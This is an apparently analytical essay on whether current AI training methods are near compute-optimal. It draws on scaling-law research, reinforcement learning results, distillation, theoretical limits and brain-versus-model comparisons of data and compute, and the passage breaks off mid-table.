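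METR's estimated task length for GPT-5.2 was about 6 hours, or 90 times GPT-4's, even though the two models had similar pretraining losses. The losses may look more similar than they are, because OpenAI seems to have changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If each new token covers more text, it is harder to predict, which would hide some of the improvement in pretraining. Still, that could hardly account for a 90-fold difference in task length. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* also acknowledges that reasoning step by step doesn't lower the loss, even though it makes models far more capable.

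Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar pattern in broader measures, with faster progress on three of four. In the trend that best fit these measures, reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in its main index to April 2024, months before o1. Either the date is imprecise or something other than reasoning models, such as better data, had already sped up progress.

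Some of the improvement also came from using more compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Companies could therefore increase reinforcement learning compute about 27-fold before it matched pretraining. OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI did something similar between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Once the two stages use about the same amount of compute, reinforcement learning compute can't keep growing much faster than the total, so some forecasters expect the recent acceleration to be temporary.

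### How far reinforcement learning scales

Loss in pretraining keeps falling slowly as compute grows, but success rates in reinforcement learning level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted them with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B close to 2, as in the paper's best recipe, a model needs three times C_mid for 90% of the possible gain and about ten times C_mid for 99%. Beyond that, more compute adds very little unless something else changes.

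Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely matched the second half.

They also found that different methods have different ceilings. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. If those estimates are right, no amount of compute would get the less precise version to 60%, so for that goal it isn't near-optimal for any k. The fix made little difference once the same model had the team's other improvements, which suggests that those improvements partly solved the same problem.

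Most of the other changes tested affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling, not how high the ceiling was. But allowing longer answers or using a larger model raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

More practice tasks can raise the ceiling too. *CUA-Gym* (2026) compared training on about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks that involve operating a computer. Larger sets consistently gave better results, and the run with 12,000 tasks showed no sign of levelling off. A ceiling measured with one model and one set of problems therefore doesn't establish a limit for the method in general.

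Later studies show these predictions have limits. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then continued training until they had used nearly twice as much compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions worked well for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning.

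In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn to play two video games. They successfully predicted performance with up to 100 times more compute, but in one game the best model size did not grow steadily with compute. They connect this to the known problem that learning one skill can hold back others, and argue that not every task will have a scaling law.

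### Whether this refutes near-optimality

Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models used roughly a tenth of the training compute otherwise needed to reach a given score on science and mathematics benchmarks. A claim in early 2024 that nobody could beat current methods by more than a small factor would therefore have been wrong about those benchmarks, though it could still have been right about text-prediction loss, because reinforcement learning isn't a better way to predict text.

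One way to defend the claim that current methods are near-optimal is to limit it to learning from a given body of data. The narrower claim is compatible with everything reinforcement learning has achieved, but it is much less useful for forecasting AGI. If developers can change the data or the goal of training, a limit on text prediction won't stop effective compute from growing.

OpenAI describes pretraining as the process that creates a model's intelligence, and later training as a way to bring out abilities the model already has. If that is right, reinforcement learning would keep helping only as long as pretraining supplied more abilities to bring out.

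Cheng and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving models 1,024 attempts at each problem. In mathematics, reinforcement learning usually made a single attempt more likely to succeed, but the trained model often solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts than the original. One would expect this if training makes a model's usual methods more reliable and its rarer ones less common.

However, on a planning task that was very hard for the original model, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Training can therefore also enable a model to solve problems that it previously couldn't solve in a practical number of attempts.

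The team also found that the trained model used fewer methods per problem than the original model, an average of 2.7 compared with 3.2. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 attempts at that problem. The original model might still have been capable of using those methods, since a method it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

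Whether such abilities are new may not matter much for timelines. If training takes a model from finding a proof once in a million attempts to finding it half the time, that is an enormous practical improvement. But whether the abilities are new does matter for how long the gains will last, because the model needs some initial success to learn from.

Pretraining has also started improving quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of research then produced results just as the company had unused compute. OpenAI gives a similar account and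 attributes only a smaller part of the change to AI systems doing research.

OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so training on more code could also have lowered it. The published figures don't separate the effects of compute, data and algorithms, so we can't tell from them how much of the acceleration came from better learning algorithms.

### Are synthetic data and distillation better data or better algorithms?

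Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of a model called BERT while using only 3% of its training compute. That is a compute multiplier of about 33 if BERT already exists, but training both models takes 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation therefore saves no compute on the first small model, though developers save a lot if they train many small models from the same large one.

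Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one, affects estimates of progress because, as Epoch AI points out, studies usually count only the smaller model's training compute. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so estimates that include distilled models can show very fast progress even when the frontier is moving slowly.

But some distillation improves learning itself. In one experiment, researchers distilled a 300-million-parameter model into a new model of the same size, which had a lower loss. The improvement can't have come from a larger model, so it makes more sense to call it algorithmic. Synthetic data is similarly hard to classify. When a model generates thousands of solutions and a program discards the wrong ones, the result is new data, but producing it takes compute and a method for generating and checking answers.

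How a forecaster classifies synthetic data matters less than classifying it consistently. A forecaster who includes it when measuring past progress also has to include it when judging whether current methods are near-optimal. Otherwise they might conclude that algorithms have little room left to improve and cut their forecast of future progress, even though much of the past progress came from data. They also need to count the compute used to generate the data, or they will mistake extra compute for greater efficiency.

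*The sample efficiency black hole* argues that the success of open models shows how important data is. Open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, and their developers can copy data by querying closed models but can't copy the secret methods used to train them. *What I learned this week* (2025) estimates that a trillion tokens from Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $25 million, though its author doesn't know whether a trillion is the right amount.

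However, the small gap is weak evidence, because open developers can also catch up by using published methods or making the same discoveries themselves. DeepSeek, for example, combined Muon with its own version of hyper-connections.

### Whether the gains from data can continue

The text collections in the 2026 experiment mostly came from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. Researchers improved the collections largely by choosing better parts of the archive, which they can't do forever. One forecaster expected progress to slow when the supply of text ran out between 2028 and 2031. Someone replied that developers had arguably run out already, and that progress had continued because they were making more text.

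Developers can produce training data most easily where a computer can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that a model can write many mathematics problems and keep only the solutions that pass. Much other work can't be checked this way, so developers need human experts to write examples and marking guides. *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and gives the example of specialists hired to turn old documents into polished Word files.

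Millidge moved his own forecast slightly later because of this. He argues that if models need so much expert help with each skill, they still lack the core learning ability that an AGI must have. Covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive.

A commenter argued the opposite. AI companies can identify valuable skills that their models lack, build training tasks for them and include those tasks in the next large training run. Even if models never learn as efficiently as people do, repeating this process could automate most jobs within about a decade. Automation would come sooner if models began to generalise better from the skills they already had, or if AI systems took over building the tasks. The commenter didn't know how much it would cost to cover every major occupation as thoroughly as mathematics and programming, or how quickly that cost would fall.

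## What theory says about the room left for improvement

A mathematical limit could show that training methods are near-optimal because it would also cover methods that nobody has thought of, whereas past progress can't rule out a new method very different from anything people have tried. Theorists have explained parts of the scaling laws, but none of their results shows that current methods are near-optimal.

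### The floor, the constant and the exponent

When a developer divides compute well between model size and data, loss follows

L = E + A × (C/C₀)^(−γ)

C₀ is a reference amount of compute. A better method could change the floor E, the constant A or the exponent γ.

No method can have a lower average loss than a perfect predictor, whose loss is called the entropy of the text. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Gwern Branwen began in 2020, cites Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate for English of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, which Shannon got by asking people to guess the next character. The refitted Chinchilla floor of 1.82 is about 0.66 bits per character if a token averages four characters. But that floor is an extrapolation from one collection of text, and a model that reads more of the preceding passage can have a lower floor.

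Chinchilla's total loss was only about 9% above the floor, according to the refitted formula. Its training method could still be far from optimal, because another method might have reached the same loss with far less compute. Closing the remaining 9% gap may also require the hardest skills. *The Scaling Hypothesis* calculates that always choosing the right pronoun, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the difference.

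A better constant saves the same factor of compute at every scale, whereas a better exponent saves more as compute grows. If two methods perform equally at C₀, the compute multiplier of the steeper one is

(C/C₀)^(γ_new/γ_old − 1)

Suppose one new method is 10 times as efficient as the old one at every scale, while another has no advantage at 10^18 FLOP but has a 20% larger exponent (0.214 instead of 0.178).

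| Training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier with a better constant | Multiplier with a better exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10^23 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 10 | 55 |
| 10^29 | 10 | 160 |

In a test at 10^20 FLOP, the method with the better constant would beat the one with the better exponent, but at Grok 4's scale it would need more than five times as much compute as the other. A forecaster who assumes that current methods are within a fixed factor of the best at every scale is therefore assuming that nobody will find a better exponent.

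### Evidence that the exponent comes from the data

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large shares of the same data. In all four fields, the error fell as a power law in the amount of data. Better architectures and optimizers lowered the error but did not change the exponent.

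The measured exponents, which describe how quickly error falls as training data grows, ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, while most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data with an exponent of 0.5, and about 20,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.07. This gap is only weak evidence that learners could be far more efficient, because the theory often relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as that one of the models the learner can choose from fits the data perfectly.

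*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for translation with up to 512 million sentence pairs. The same data exponent, about 0.25, fitted an ordinary Transformer, a Transformer with an LSTM decoder, and a GPT-style model. Filtering the text or adding noise barely changed the exponent. With an exponent of 0.25, a design whose constant is 10% worse than another's needs about 1.46 times as much data (1.1^4) to match the other's loss at any scale.

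Training on sentences that another model had translated made the exponent significantly worse, so the harm from synthetic data can grow with scale. Bansal and colleagues also warn that their finding may not hold for very different architectures.

Several theories explain why data would matter so much. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) treats examples as points on a d-dimensional surface, where d is the number of independent ways the examples vary. A model predicts a new point from the training points near it. Halving the distance between neighbours takes 2^d times as many points, so learning is slower when d is large. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) predicts a scaling exponent of about 4/d, which would be 0.1 for data with 40 dimensions.

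The prediction worked well for artificial data, but the relationship was less clear for real images. Bahri and colleagues also proved only a minimum rate at which loss falls. They expect that loss generally falls no faster than a similar power law, but they haven't proved it. In their experiments, networks that learned their own features had noticeably better exponents than networks with random features, so the exponent also depends on the learner.

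Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, instead treat prediction as a long list of separate skills and facts, which a model learns in order of usefulness. Suppose the k-th item on the list helps with a share of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Once a model has learned the first n items, the reducible loss comes from all the rarer ones:

L − E ∝ Σ k^(−(α+1)) over all k > n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α)

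If every item takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, so the exponent for model size is α. If a model needs τ examples to learn an item, the rarest item it can learn from D examples satisfies D × n^(−(α+1)) ≈ τ. The exponent for data is then α/(α+1). *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) reaches the same expression from an even simpler model, which it calls "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning.

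In this model, a learner that needs half as many examples of each skill needs half as much data at every scale, so only the constant in the power law improves. To improve the exponent, it would have to learn rare skills without seeing so many examples of them, perhaps by working them out from common ones. The theory assumes this doesn't happen, so it can't show that it's impossible. The evidence from real language models is also tentative. Loss followed a power law for the six smallest of seven models, but the largest did not fit.

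*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós et al., 2026) makes the most precise prediction. It measures how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer (exponent a) and how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance (exponent b). Because correlations weaken with distance, a model needs more data to distinguish the distant ones from chance. The distance over which a model can use correlations therefore grows with the amount of training data D as D^(1/(2b)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−a/(2b)).

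For a collection of simple stories, a was 0.325 and b was 0.88, which gives a predicted data exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed with experiments on small Transformers, without any adjustment to fit the results.

Cagnetta and colleagues write that this seems to indicate a fundamental limit, but they qualify the claim. In earlier experiments on artificial data, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, beat the equivalent limit because their structure suited the data. A better kind of learner might beat the limit for language too. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within its range, and whether it does depends on the architecture. The experiments covered ranges of only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can handle more than 100,000.

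### Methods that changed the exponent

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) showed that choosing training data carefully can make error fall faster than a power law. As a random collection grows, each new example adds less information, because it mostly repeats what the model has already seen. Their theory, worked out for a very simple classifier, recommends keeping the easiest examples when data are scarce and the hardest when data are plentiful. Keeping a fixed share gives no lasting advantage, but if developers discard a larger share as the collection grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples they keep.

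The team saw signs of this in image classifiers. But the calculation leaves out the work of collecting and ranking the discarded examples, and most of the ten ranking methods they compared did poorly on ImageNet, a large image collection. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less. Beating the power law requires keeping an even smaller share as the collection grows.

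Architecture can also change the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues had already found a steeper curve for the Transformer than for the LSTM. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) improved the Transformer's exponent in two ways. In a deep Transformer, the running signal gets larger from layer to layer, so later layers have less and less influence on it. The team restored the later layers' influence by rescaling the signal between groups of layers and adding back the output of the earliest group. They also grew the model during training, starting with fewer layers and copying the middle ones partway through, which avoids using compute on depth before the model can benefit from it.

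Rescaling alone gave a compute multiplier of 1.12 at 10^18 FLOP and 1.25 at 10^20. Adding growth raised these to 1.30 and 1.55. The team tuned each design separately. When they instead trained the rescaled model with settings tuned for an ordinary Transformer, its better exponent disappeared and only a constant gain remained. Earlier researchers who compared designs using matched settings, including Bansal and colleagues, could have missed such differences.

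To test the trend, Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters on eight times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted. It also needed only about a twentieth of the compute to match a GPT-3 model from 2020, but most of that reduction came from other improvements. The estimated multiplier relative to an ordinary modern Transformer was 1.8 at this scale, and the team projects that it would be 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP.

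These figures imply an exponent only 4 to 5% larger than the ordinary Transformer's. If the trend continued to Grok 4's scale, the multiplier would be about 3.2. The result shows that architecture can affect the exponent, but by itself it doesn't rule out that current methods are within a factor of 10 of the best.

Building in the right assumption can help in other fields too. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites a study of networks that predict the forces between atoms. These forces have symmetries. For example, rotating a molecule rotates the forces with it. Designing the networks to respect such symmetries changed the exponents for model size, data and compute.

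### Why different architectures might converge

Branwen explains the similarity between architectures by arguing that a network mainly needs to pass signals forward through its layers, and error signals back during training, without letting either explode or die out. Once a design does this, its built-in assumptions matter less as data and compute grow, because the network can learn whatever structure it needs. By this account, Transformers have no special ingredient. *The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests that older recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, would probably have worked too, at a higher cost.

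In 2022 Branwen predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that even attention might turn out to be unnecessary, since "it all washes out at scale". According to a later note in the same essay, however, networks without attention have remained distinctly inferior and developers don't use them in practice. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM also counts against a strong version of the view. Chen and colleagues' results fit the emphasis on clean signals better, since their rescaling method works by improving the flow of signals. This suggests that ordinary Transformers still have a problem with signal flow.

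Even if Branwen is right, current methods could be far from optimal, because the known architectures could all be about equally good without being close to the best possible. Branwen is confident that hugely superior architectures exist, with better constants and exponents, and thinks today's designs are too similar to reveal them.

### What perfect prediction would look like

Theory does describe an ideal learner. A Bayesian predictor starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. It raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the data well, then averages their predictions:

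P(next | past) = Σ P(h | past) × P(next | h, past), summed over all hypotheses h

For example, if every possible bias of a coin is equally likely at first, then after 7 heads in 10 flips the chance of another head is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 67%. If the prior is correct, no other method has a lower expected loss.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff extended this idea to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. A program K bits long gets a weight of 2^(−K), so simpler explanations start with more weight. The combined predictor assigns any text at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the program assigns to it. Its total loss is therefore at most K bits higher than the program's, however long the text is.

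Over Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, Solomonoff's predictor would have an average loss at most 0.004 higher than that of any one-gigabyte (8-billion-bit) program. Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 40 times this bound. Nobody knows whether a one-gigabyte program can predict text almost perfectly, but if one can, Chinchilla's data contained enough information for much better predictions than Chinchilla made.

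But nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because that would require determining which programs eventually produce an output, and no algorithm can do this in every case. *The Scaling Hypothesis* also mentions a universal algorithm that is the fastest possible for all problems, apart from constant factors. Those factors would require a computer bigger than the universe, so the algorithm is near-optimal only if k can be extremely large.

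Trained Transformers can come close to the Bayesian answer on problems simple enough for researchers to calculate it. In these experiments, researchers generate huge numbers of small tasks, such as fitting a line to noisy points, and train a Transformer to predict the next value. The trained model can then make nearly ideal predictions on a new task of the same kind without changing its parameters. Branwen describes this as amortized Bayesian inference, meaning that the developer does a large amount of computation once, during training, and each later inference takes little.

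We can learn little from this about whether the training was efficient. The Bayesian answer has the lowest expected loss on these tasks, so any sufficiently flexible network should approach it after enough successful training, even if the training method wastes most of its compute. A statistician can fit the line with a short formula, while the Transformer needs a vast number of practice tasks to learn an equivalent procedure.

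### Whether any proved limit applies to real language

Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the compute needed to reach a given loss on real language. The entropy of the text sets a minimum for the loss but not for the compute needed to reach it. Theorems about how much data a learner needs usually deal with worst cases or idealised data, and real text could be much easier to learn. Proving a bound for real text would require a mathematical description of human language that nobody has. Even for precisely defined problems, it is usually very hard to prove that no faster algorithm exists.

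A learner has to read the text it learns from, which sets a trivial lower bound on compute. At one operation per token, reading Chinchilla's training text takes 1.4 trillion operations. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training Chinchilla took about 420 billion times as many. As far as anyone has proved, the best method could need any amount of compute between those two figures.

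## The human brain as a test

The human brain is the only known system that can learn almost any intellectual skill, so it provides a test of current methods that theory can't. A person reaches general intelligence with the experience of one upbringing and the computation of one brain, plus whatever evolution supplied. If current methods need vastly more data or compute to do the same, they are far from optimal.

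### How much text people and models learn from

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (originally titled *The sample efficiency black hole*) that AI models train on vastly more data than people take in. He estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Another estimate of an adult's total is about a billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4 on 33 trillion tokens, 165,000 times Patel's figure for a person and 33,000 times the higher estimate.

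There is a similar gap in driving, which a teenager learns in about 20 hours. Even if the teenager's previous 16 years count as training, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

One popular explanation is that brains are simply bigger. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, while Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, and larger models do need less data. But the Chinchilla formula limits how much size can help. At the best mix of size and data, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so its data penalty can grow to equal the old total of both before the loss gets any worse. The data it needs therefore shrinks by a factor of

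(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The figure is 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the refitted ones. Patel puts it at about 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

The formula is about loss, though, and loss is a poor measure of what people learn. Branwen points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do. People have therefore learned something different from less data, rather than reaching a model's loss with it, and we can't use the formula to estimate how much data a network would need to learn the same thing.

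### Whether the comparison is fair

A reply to this kind of argument, published online the same month, attributes most of the gap to comparing a person who already knows a great deal with a network that starts from random numbers. A learner driver, for example, has spent nearly two decades learning to see, move and guess what other people will do.

In a 2018 experiment, researchers removed familiar cues from a simple video game, for example by drawing meaningful objects as plain blocks. When they hid the main cues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2, and explored almost at random. In a similar game, hiding most kinds of cue made little difference to a learning program, which had never relied on them. Much of people's speed at new tasks therefore comes from what they already know. Once trained, language models also learn new tasks quickly, and can often pick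 up an unfamiliar notation from one example.

The reply also includes the other senses. The eyes send the brain roughly 12 million bits of distinct information a second, or about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12. That is 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text, at 4 bits per token. But most of the visual information is repetitive, and blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes estimates that over 99% of sensory data is visual, so on these figures a blind child receives at most about a seventh as much information as the text contains.

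Evolution gives people a further head start, but it can't have supplied a finished model, because the genome's roughly 3 billion base pairs hold at most 750 megabytes, while frontier models take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings and good goals for learning. Those could be very valuable. Innate curiosity, for instance, steers a child towards informative experiences, and similar rewards have helped programs play games where points are rare.

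Byrnes, whom the reply criticised, answered that his point was different. He argued that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. If anyone could, it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The reply's author gave a 60% chance that an enlarged version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though it would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current car computer.

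Byrnes's version of the argument is harder to dismiss because it allows the machine a lifetime of experience first. Patel similarly argues that an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, while developers still hire hundreds of experts to add one skill to a trained model. However, his evidence is mainly job listings from data companies, which show what developers buy but not how little a model could learn from.

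Branwen finds none of the usual explanations satisfactory. One is that children choose what to learn about, but they often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. He suggests, though he thinks it unlikely, that brains are extremely large networks that change quickly in response to a small amount of varied data. Such networks would memorise little but generalise well. Developers could test this by training a model with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps at a high learning rate.

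### Training with little data and much compute

Developers have had little reason to use data sparingly while text was plentiful, so their usual methods may understate how much networks can learn from limited data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with no limit on compute but only 200 million tokens of web text, the amount Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood. With standard settings, extra passes over the text and extra parameters eventually made the models worse at predicting new text, and the lowest loss was 3.75.

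They improved the results further by raising weight decay to about 30 times its usual value, which discouraged memorisation. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. They extrapolated that an unlimited number of unlimited-size models would reach a loss of 3.17, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. The best ensemble they trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reached a loss that the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match.

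The improvement seems to be in the constant rather than the exponent. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and all their recipes had data exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. If people do learn with a larger exponent, these techniques don't reproduce it.

The team reports a larger gain from further training on mathematics. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a model trained on 73 billion, a 17.5-fold reduction in data. But the model trained on more data used settings from an earlier paper. With 4 billion tokens, the team improved on those settings by 10 points, and almost 4 of those points came from using smaller batches, so the baseline was again weakly tuned.

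In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further, training models of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate during training and saved a copy of the model at each low point. Each new copy also learned from the previous one's predictions, and they used a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the final ensemble. After a total of 256 passes over the text, the baseline would have needed about 12 times as much data to match the method. Increasing the total to 960 passes, nearly four times the compute, raised that figure only to 12.9.

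A 13-fold saving is large compared with most gains in controlled tests of compute efficiency. But most of the 165,000-fold gap remains, and the resulting models are still far less capable than a person. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, who work with a similar amount of text, have also found that teaching a model in a planned order, as schools do, helps very little.

Other ways of stretching data run into limits. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much fresh text a repeated or paraphrased token can replace. They added a term to the Chinchilla formula:

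L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η is the value of each one compared with a fresh token. As D′ grows, η falls so fast that the total benefit levels off. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fit implies that endless repetition is worth at most about 5 times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters, and 2.5 times for one with 7 billion. The figure for 7 billion is an extrapolation, since the largest model tested had 600 million parameters.

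A more promising technique, cited in the reply to the data argument, trains a model to predict patterns from a simple grid simulation before training it on text. Its inventors reported that this saved both data and compute. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity, but the improvement vanished when they chose better random starting values for the model. With extra compute, the technique still helped on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not on a billion. When total compute was equal, repeating the real text always gave a loss at least as low as the technique did.

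Byrnes doubts that tricks like repetition reveal much about people anyway. Someone who replays a memory pays less attention to the world, so the replay displaces new experience rather than adding to it.

### Saving data need not save compute

Most of these methods use more computation to learn from less text. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, the 960 passes took about 10^21 FLOP, roughly six times what Zhao and colleagues used to train a model on 23 billion tokens.

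In an online discussion about whether models can learn a fact from a single encounter, one suggestion was that a developer could turn the fact into many practice examples and train the model on those. This might take a few orders of magnitude more compute, but the model would learn the fact from one real example. On this view, a model that needs a lot of data can still learn if it is given more compute, and a more data-efficient method brings AGI closer only if it also reduces the compute needed.

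Programs can also use more computation to make up for less data by practising in a simulation they have learned. Dreamer 4 learned to predict how the game Minecraft responds to a player's actions, then trained in a simulation made from those predictions. It learned to find diamonds from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game, and beat earlier methods that had used 100 times as much data. But each hour of real experience then requires many hours of simulated practice, which raises the cost of computing.

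The brain may also make up for a lack of data with computation. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Byrnes starts from an estimate that matching the brain's activity takes about 10^15 FLOP per second. Thirty years is roughly 10^9 seconds, so

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The brain's total compute, divided among 200 million words, is 5 × 10^15 FLOP per word. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^11 per token to train V4, or 17,000 times less. So the brain learns from 165,000 times less data but uses only 10 times less compute in total. Much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with words, so the figure per word is only a way of dividing up the total. But a forecaster clearly can't infer from the gap in data how much compute a better method would save.

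### The gap in compute

Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much compute as this estimate for the brain, yet Grok 4 is not an AGI. If the best findable method needs only 10^24 FLOP, and current methods are within a factor of 10 of it, then by the bound k × C\*, 10^25 FLOP should have been enough for AGI. Anyone who believes that current methods are near-optimal must therefore reject some part of the comparison.

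They could argue that the estimate for the brain is too low. Closing the whole gap would require the brain to perform the equivalent of 5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. There is some support for a higher figure, because an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. But much of that detail may be irrelevant to thinking. Transistors are also complicated to describe in full physical detail, but computers use them only as switches. The brain also runs on 10 to 20 watts, which limits how much it can compute. One estimate that accounts for this limit is equivalent to about 10^16 FLOP per second, which leaves a 50-fold gap.

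Byrnes thinks 10^15 is too high because it is the computation needed to simulate neurons rather than to achieve the same results. For example, some circuits of neurons produce a steady rhythm. Simulating 30 neurons and all their connections takes far more arithmetic than calculating a sine wave.

A fair comparison would count evolution in the brain's total only if it also counted AI research in Grok 4's. Evolution went through an enormous number of brains before arriving at ours, and a developer who had to repeat that search would need far more than 10^24 FLOP. But the figure for Grok 4 also leaves out the decades of research and failed experiments behind it. Evolution corresponds to that research, while a lifetime of learning corresponds to the training run.

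The brain proves that an efficient learner can exist, but perhaps nobody could discover its methods without a search as long as evolution's. In that case, current methods could be near-optimal by the definition used here and still be hundreds of times worse than the brain.

The best reason to doubt the 500-fold figure is that people and models learn different things. One person masters one or two professions, while a language model learns something about nearly all of them, along with dozens of languages and a vast number of facts. If an AGI had to master 100 professions, and each took a separate lifetime of learning, the total would be 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's training run. The true total is lower, because a lawyer and an engineer share most of their early learning. But it is plausible that breadth accounts for a factor of 50 and that the estimate for the brain is 10 times too low.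 Together, these corrections would account for the whole gap, so the comparison can't rule out that current methods use compute near-optimally.

The AI company Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives more direct evidence that at least some current methods are wasteful. It reports that Magic matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, or half of what GPT-3 took. Magic then trained with 10 times as much, for about $4 million, and clearly beat every open base model on perplexity. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the larger run took about 1.5 × 10^24, close to the estimate for a human lifetime. A training recipe can include better data, so learning algorithms may account for only part of the saving. But the best recipe that could be found was clearly more than 10 times as efficient as the one behind V4 Pro, one of the best open models of 2026.

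### One law for brains and networks

A 2022 forecast made the opposite case, that brains and artificial networks get about the same results from the same compute. Its author proposed that a system's ability depends mainly on the number of operations it performs while learning:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations in each step and T is the number of steps. He estimated P for eight brains or parts of brains and nine artificial networks, then compared the order with a rough ranking by intelligence. These are some of his estimates:

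| System | Operations while learning | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Honey bee brain | 10^17 | Find its way and forage |
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10^17 | Classify images |
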